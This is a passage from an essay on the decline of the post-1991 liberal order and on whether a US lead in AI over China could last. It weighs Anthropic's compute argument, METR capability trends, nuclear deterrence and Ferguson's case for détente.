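### Did the liberal order defeat itself?

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, thinks these failures had a common cause. In *Bound to Fail* (2019) he argues that a country can build a liberal international order only when it is a liberal democracy and has no equal in power, because a country with equals has to worry about the balance of power. The United States was in that position after 1991. It tried to draw other countries into Western-led institutions, open up the world economy and spread democracy, and Mearsheimer believes that success in any of these efforts was bound to provoke resistance.

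His main reason is nationalism, which he considers a stronger force than liberalism. People resent foreigners who try to remake their governments, as Iraqis did. They also resent international bodies that make decisions for them and, in many cases, high immigration. These resentments help explain why Britain voted to leave the European Union. Open trade sent factory jobs abroad and let financial crises spread quickly, so many voters in the leading democracies turned against the order their governments had built. Trade also made China rich, and China then became strong enough to end the unipolarity that the order depended on.

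Mearsheimer is most persuasive on China, where he identifies a policy that directly strengthened a rival. His claim that failure was inevitable is harder to accept, because the United States could have decided not to invade Iraq, or regulated its banks more strictly, without giving up the liberal order. He has also been too pessimistic before. In 1990 he expected Europe to become more violent without the Cold War, but most of the continent became more peaceful and united, though Ukraine is a terrible exception.

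Fukuyama accepts most of the bad news but denies that it refutes him. In his 2024 essay *Boredom at the End of History, Part I*, he writes that people ask him a couple of times a week when he will recant. He answers that few people unhappy with liberal democracy can describe a better system. As in 1989, he sees no universal appeal in religious or nationalist alternatives. China is the hardest case for him, but there is little sign that people elsewhere want to live under its system.

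This is a good defense of the thesis about ideas, but liberal democracy can lose ground even without a universal rival. Hindu nationalism has no appeal in Hungary, nor Hungarian nationalism in India, but each can weaken democracy at home. If Mearsheimer is right about nationalism, liberal democracy may face a different challenger in every country rather than the single rival Fukuyama looked for.

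Fukuyama also has two explanations for the discontent. In the 2024 essay he blames the boredom that his 1992 book predicted. But in a 2014 reassessment, which The New Republic summarizes, he conceded that he had underestimated how hard it is to build an effective democratic government, and said that democracies survive by providing services, prosperity and security. Better government might reduce the discontent if people are angry because democracy failed them, but it will not help much if they are bored because democracy succeeded.

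Mounk proposes two tests of the thesis. Citizens of liberal democracies should value their system and reject authoritarian alternatives, and citizens of autocracies should eventually grow dissatisfied with theirs. He concludes that democracies have already failed the first test, and his best example is Hungary. In 1997 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina in 1975. Hungary was well above that level and had changed governments several times through free elections, but its voters kept supporting Viktor Orbán as he took control of the courts and much of the press. By 2020 Mounk considered the country an elected dictatorship.

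He thought it too early to judge the second condition. Populist leaders claim to be more democratic than the elites they replaced, so they have trouble justifying repression once their popularity fades. Their citizens also still remember being free. The figures since 2020 are inconclusive. Most countries that Freedom House rated Not Free in 2005 are still Not Free, but their governments have to keep suppressing new demands for basic rights. That suggests autocracy can last a long time without satisfying the people who live under it.

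### The causes, sorted

Some of the erosion came from rivals catching up:

- China's economy grew faster than those of the United States and its allies, and paid for a much larger military at a steady share of output.
- China acquired enough advanced technology to contest the seas near its coast.
- Russia recovered from the collapse of the 1990s and became willing to use force to regain influence.
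- Authoritarian governments became more repressive at home and cooperated to weaken election monitoring and civil society abroad.

The rest came from the leading democracies' own conduct and domestic politics:

- They opened their markets to China in the hope of political change that never came, which also helped China to catch up.
- The United States invaded Iraq and discredited the promotion of democracy.
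- Poorly regulated banks caused the crisis of 2008.
- NATO expanded in a way that Russia resented, though scholars disagree about how much this contributed to the war in Ukraine.
- Voters lost confidence in their institutions and elected populists, some of whom then weakened courts and the press.
- In 2025 the United States canceled most of its foreign aid programs and began to withdraw from international organizations, the kind of disengagement that Wohlforth had warned about in 1999.

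## Could a lead in AI last longer? The argument and the scholars' judgments

After 1991 the United States had the world's largest economy and its strongest army, but neither made it grow faster than China. A lead in AI might instead widen through recursive self-improvement, even if the leader's rival made no mistakes.

No historian or scholar of international relations appears to have discussed the phrase "eternal 1991." Tegmark, a physicist, criticizes the entente strategy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson responds to *2028*, Anthropic's May 2026 paper on competition with China. Brooks, Wohlforth and Shifrinson argue about American primacy in general, and several political scientists have asked what the first country to build very advanced AI could do with it. Each of these discussions is relevant to some step of Amodei's argument.

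### How a lead might grow

Anthropic's case starts with compute, the computing power that advanced chips provide. A company with more compute can train larger models and run more experiments, which is how researchers find better training methods. As AI takes over more of that research, compute also limits how many AI systems a company can put to work on it. Anthropic concludes that an advantage in chips grows into an advantage in methods, and then into "a durable lead in AI itself."

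The gap in chips is already wide. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Another study estimates that the United States will have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightens export controls.

In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" and thought the United States might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. To do so, Washington would have to stop chip smuggling, keep Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centers, and prevent distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic imagines that the lead would still be growing in 2028 if Washington took these steps, but that Chinese models might be only a few months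 behind if it did not. The longer lead is a goal rather than a forecast, and its upper end matches the two years that Amodei had called the most he could imagine. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in policies that hold back its Chinese competitors.

### What twelve months is worth

The value of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 20, 2026) that the length of the tasks models can complete, most of them in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. At that pace, a 12-month lead is about 3.3 doublings, so the leader's models could complete tasks about 10 times as long as its rival's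 could. In early 2025 METR had estimated a doubling time of about seven months, and at that pace the tasks would be only about 3 times as long.

| Lead | Ratio if ability doubles every 3.6 months | Ratio if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | about 3 | about 1.8 |
| 12 months | about 10 | about 3.3 |
| 24 months | about 100 | about 11 |

Suppose the leader's best model can handle tasks that take a person 30 hours. At the faster pace, a rival 12 months behind can handle three-hour tasks, and one 24 months behind can handle 18-minute tasks.

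As long as both countries keep doubling at the same pace, the ratio stays the same. Recursive self-improvement could increase it. Suppose the leader's AI becomes good enough at research to cut the doubling time from 3.6 months to 1.8, and the rival reaches the same point 12 months later. During that year the leader improves about a hundredfold and the rival tenfold, so the ratio rises from 10 to 100. Then the rival speeds up too, and the ratio stops rising. To keep increasing it, the leader would have to keep finding new ways to accelerate, or prevent the rival from ever achieving the first speedup.

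By the same arithmetic, the leader's advantage shrinks when progress slows. If the doubling time returns to seven months for both countries, the ratio produced by a 12-month lead eventually falls to 3.3. If AI reaches a ceiling, the rival catches up a year after the leader reaches it. The speed limits on AI development that Amodei now favors would also reduce the ratio, though he hopes they would make the technology safer.

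Task length is also not the same as military power. A country whose models can do tasks ten times as long does not have ten times as many ships, or soldiers who know how to use what the models produce. The two are closest in cyberattack, because the weapon is software. Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls use. But Ferguson reports Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within 6 to 18 months.

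### Being first and putting it to use

A technical lead can slow the spread of AI in one respect, because chips are physical objects that governments can try to track. But American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and the *Financial Times* has reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. Ideas are harder to contain than chips. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is a particular problem for Amodei's plan. The coalition is supposed to attract other countries by sharing its AI, and rivals could distill any model it sells abroad.

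The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that being first matters less than people think. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he finds that technologies with many uses, such as machine tools and computers, changed the balance of power when a country adopted them widely, over decades. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading industrial power because it spread machine tools through many industries and trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. Japan later made better consumer electronics and memory chips than the United States, but the United States used computers in more of its economy.

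If AI follows the same pattern, having the world's best model may matter less than how many of a country's companies, hospitals and army units know how to use last year's. China wouldn't necessarily win, though. Ding has argued elsewhere that it is worse at spreading new technology through its economy than at inventing it.

Anthropic accepts much of this. It names adoption at home and distribution abroad as separate fronts in the competition, and says China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. It still considers the quality of the models most important, and it expects military uses to spread unusually quickly. Anthropic writes that a government with a new ability to find targets or coordinate drones could field it in "weeks, not years."

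James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, expects it to take longer. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that even if AI came up with a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories and train the troops, and the organizations involved would disagree about thousands of small decisions. Anthropic's timetable is plausible for cyberattacks and for software in existing weapons, but Fearon's is more convincing for anything that has to be made in a factory.

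Fukuyama has a similar doubt about the economic benefits. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, he argues that a shortage of intelligence is not what limits economic growth, and he disputes the expectation of some people in Silicon Valley that advanced AI will raise growth to 10 or 20 percent a year. An engineer at an AI company had suggested that AI would soon bring clean water to poor cities. Fukuyama answers that people already know what a good water system looks like, and that cities lack one because residents don't want to pay more, unions fear for jobs, and armed gangs profit from selling water. If he is right, the carrot in Amodei's strategy may be weaker than it appears, because a country that joined the coalition would get excellent advice but still face the same political obstacles to using it.

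### The nuclear limit

Amodei's plan also requires that the lead give democracies a military superiority their rivals cannot counter. Fearon doubts that AI can provide this against a country with nuclear weapons. Such a country can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so even a weak state can deter a strong one. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it and has failed to stop it from building nuclear weapons.

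To overcome this, the leader would need to destroy practically all of the other side's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, or stop practically all of them from arriving. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to let the leader do either with any confidence. In a surprise attack, the leader would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at the same time, through thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. The other side could take countermeasures without having the best AI. It could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or move its missile submarines into Lake Baikal. If the leader built a perfect missile shield, the other side could smuggle bombs into the leader's cities.

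Fearon allows that a lead in AI could bring some military advantage. The leader might be able to seize or defend territory that matters less to its opponent. If it could disable an enemy's military communications while protecting its own, it might fight far more effectively for a while. He also admits that his argument fails if AI can control people's minds, though he thinks nuclear weapons would not be the main worry then.

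China and Russia both have nuclear weapons, so the stick in Amodei's strategy is weakest against the two rivals that matter most. Nuclear weapons also let them balance against the leader more easily than European states could against Napoleon, because they don't have to match its economy or find allies as long as they can keep enough of their weapons safe. An AI lead might make China more willing to compromise over trade, but it probably could not force China to accept terms that threatened its government's survival.

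### Fear of the leader

Fearon's argument won't reassure a government that doesn't believe it. In the same collection, Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, points out that leaders act on what they expect AI to do. If they think a rival is about to gain the ability to disarm them, they may attack first, even if they are wrong. This creates a security dilemma for the entente strategy, because each step that lengthens the coalition's lead gives China more reason to worry, even if the coalition wants the lead only for protection.

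Ferguson thinks this fear is rational and compares the present with the years from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. President Truman showed striking restraint in those years, and Ferguson sees much less in Washington now. He believes China may act before the United States can use its AI against Chinese computer systems.

Ferguson expects China to act over Taiwan, where factories make nearly all of the most sophisticated chips. China could do so without invading, by collecting customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring the United States to resist. Ferguson infers China's intentions from its weak position and from the paranoia he ascribes to Marxist-Leninist leaders, which is not strong evidence that an attack is near. But the elevenfold advantage in compute that Anthropic hopes for still depends on chips from an island that China claims as its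 own, and a better AI model would not remove that dependence.

He recommends détente. The two countries would agree to limit AI, as the superpowers once limited nuclear weapons, and would work together to keep the most dangerous models from spreading. He argues that China should be willing to talk because it is behind and therefore vulnerable.

Like Ferguson, Anthropic expects weakness to make China willing to negotiate, but it wants the United States to press its advantage, whereas Ferguson wants the United States to hold back so that China does not panic. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts about safety, but thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. It also describes an overwhelming American advantage as a deterrent to aggression and, like Amodei, warns that a close race would leave less room for safety.

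The atomic precedent is discouraging for both. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it offered to put atomic energy under international control and eventually to give up its own weapons. The Soviet Union refused, blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and tested a bomb in 1949 with the help of secrets stolen by its spies. Ferguson himself notes that Moscow did not feel ready to discuss limits on strategic weapons until it had caught up. China might behave differently, but the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and it chose to build a bomb rather than accept the American offer.

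An agreement on AI would also be harder to check. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain that military and civilian AI are often the same product, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would agree to make military systems recognizable, for instance with special hardware or watermarks.

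Others assume rivals will interfere. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect great powers to sabotage any country that seems about to dominate the rest through AI, and they hope the threat of sabotage will keep everyone from trying. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to them, recommends mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. A technical lead could help deter an open attack, since the leader could retaliate. It would help less against an untraceable cyberattack or act of sabotage, and a larger lead would make sabotage more tempting.

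### Overreach and endurance

A lead in AI can encourage a country to attempt too much. Ferguson's example is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. AI helped American forces strike more than 2,000 targets in four days, but also helped them use up some of their scarcest munitions, which will take many months to replace. Iran still closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drones, and by June the United States had not found an acceptable way to reopen it by force.

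Ferguson adds that the American government has spent more on interest than on defense since 2024, and that projections show it spending twice as much on interest by 2036. Faster growth from AI could ease the debt, if Fukuyama's doubts about growth prove wrong, but it would not help a government judge which wars to avoid.

Some RAND researchers think winning is the wrong aim. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that it is dangerous to race in the belief that whoever arrives first will dominate for good. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defenses against AI-enabled weapons, so that it can cope however the race turns out. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) compares the competition to a marathon and scores each country by its gains from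 AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

These proposals would reduce the temptation to strike first, since an attack on a resilient industry achieves less. They are also compatible with much of what Anthropic wants. Its 2028 paper says there is no finish line and lists resilience as one of the fronts of the competition, defining it as political stability during the economic upheaval. But the paper says little more about resilience and concentrates on chips and models.

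### Fukuyama on science and AI

Fukuyama found a flaw in his own thesis in 1999, in "Second Thoughts," an essay for the tenth anniversary of his original article. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *History Begins Again*, he wrote that history could not end while natural science continued. The Claremont Review of Books reports that he admitted this was the one objection to his thesis he couldn't answer.

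Fukuyama was thinking mainly of biotechnology. In a 2002 talk on his book *Our Posthuman Future*, he said that revolutionaries from France to Cambodia had tried to remake society with crude tools, such as labor camps, and failed because human nature resisted. Drugs and genetic engineering might succeed where those tools had not, and if rich parents could buy better genes for their children, people might stop believing in human equality. The biologist E. O. Wilson, commenting on the 1999 essay, had already predicted that moral objections would keep people from going beyond gene therapy and minor enhancements.

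Anthropic has a similar fear about AI. It points out that dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI may remove that need. In both cases, the worry is that technology will eliminate a human obstacle that freedom has depended on.

By 2025 Fukuyama was applying the argument to technology of every kind. He told the interviewer in Walker's *AGI and the Recommencement of History* that there could be no end of history without an end of technological development. This is a serious problem for the eternal 1991, because Amodei hopes to realize "Fukuyama's dreams" with a technology that changes faster than any before it. If technology keeps changing which governments can succeed, a lead in it cannot permanently settle which ones will, though this doesn't mean that AI will destroy liberal democracy.

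Fukuyama declined to predict whether AI would advance or set back democracy in China. He said he wasn't hopeful about one popular theory, that American models would quietly spread Western ways of thinking there, because Chinese companies could train their models on Chinese writing.

His caution is understandable, because he misjudged the internet. In 2002 he thought information technology dispersed power and needed little regulation. He now believes it dispersed power too well and destroyed the sources of information that citizens could agree on.

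Fukuyama expects AI to do the reverse and concentrate power. In his 2026 conversation with Mounk, he said that the rewards would go to the people who run the largest companies, while many office workers would lose their livelihoods, and he called this "bad for democracy." A lead over China does not protect against that, and it may make governments more reluctant to restrain the companies that provide it. In the late nineteenth century, the American government responded to monopolies such as Standard Oil by passing antitrust laws and breaking some of them up. Fukuyama is not sure that future governments will be strong enough to do the same to the AI companies.
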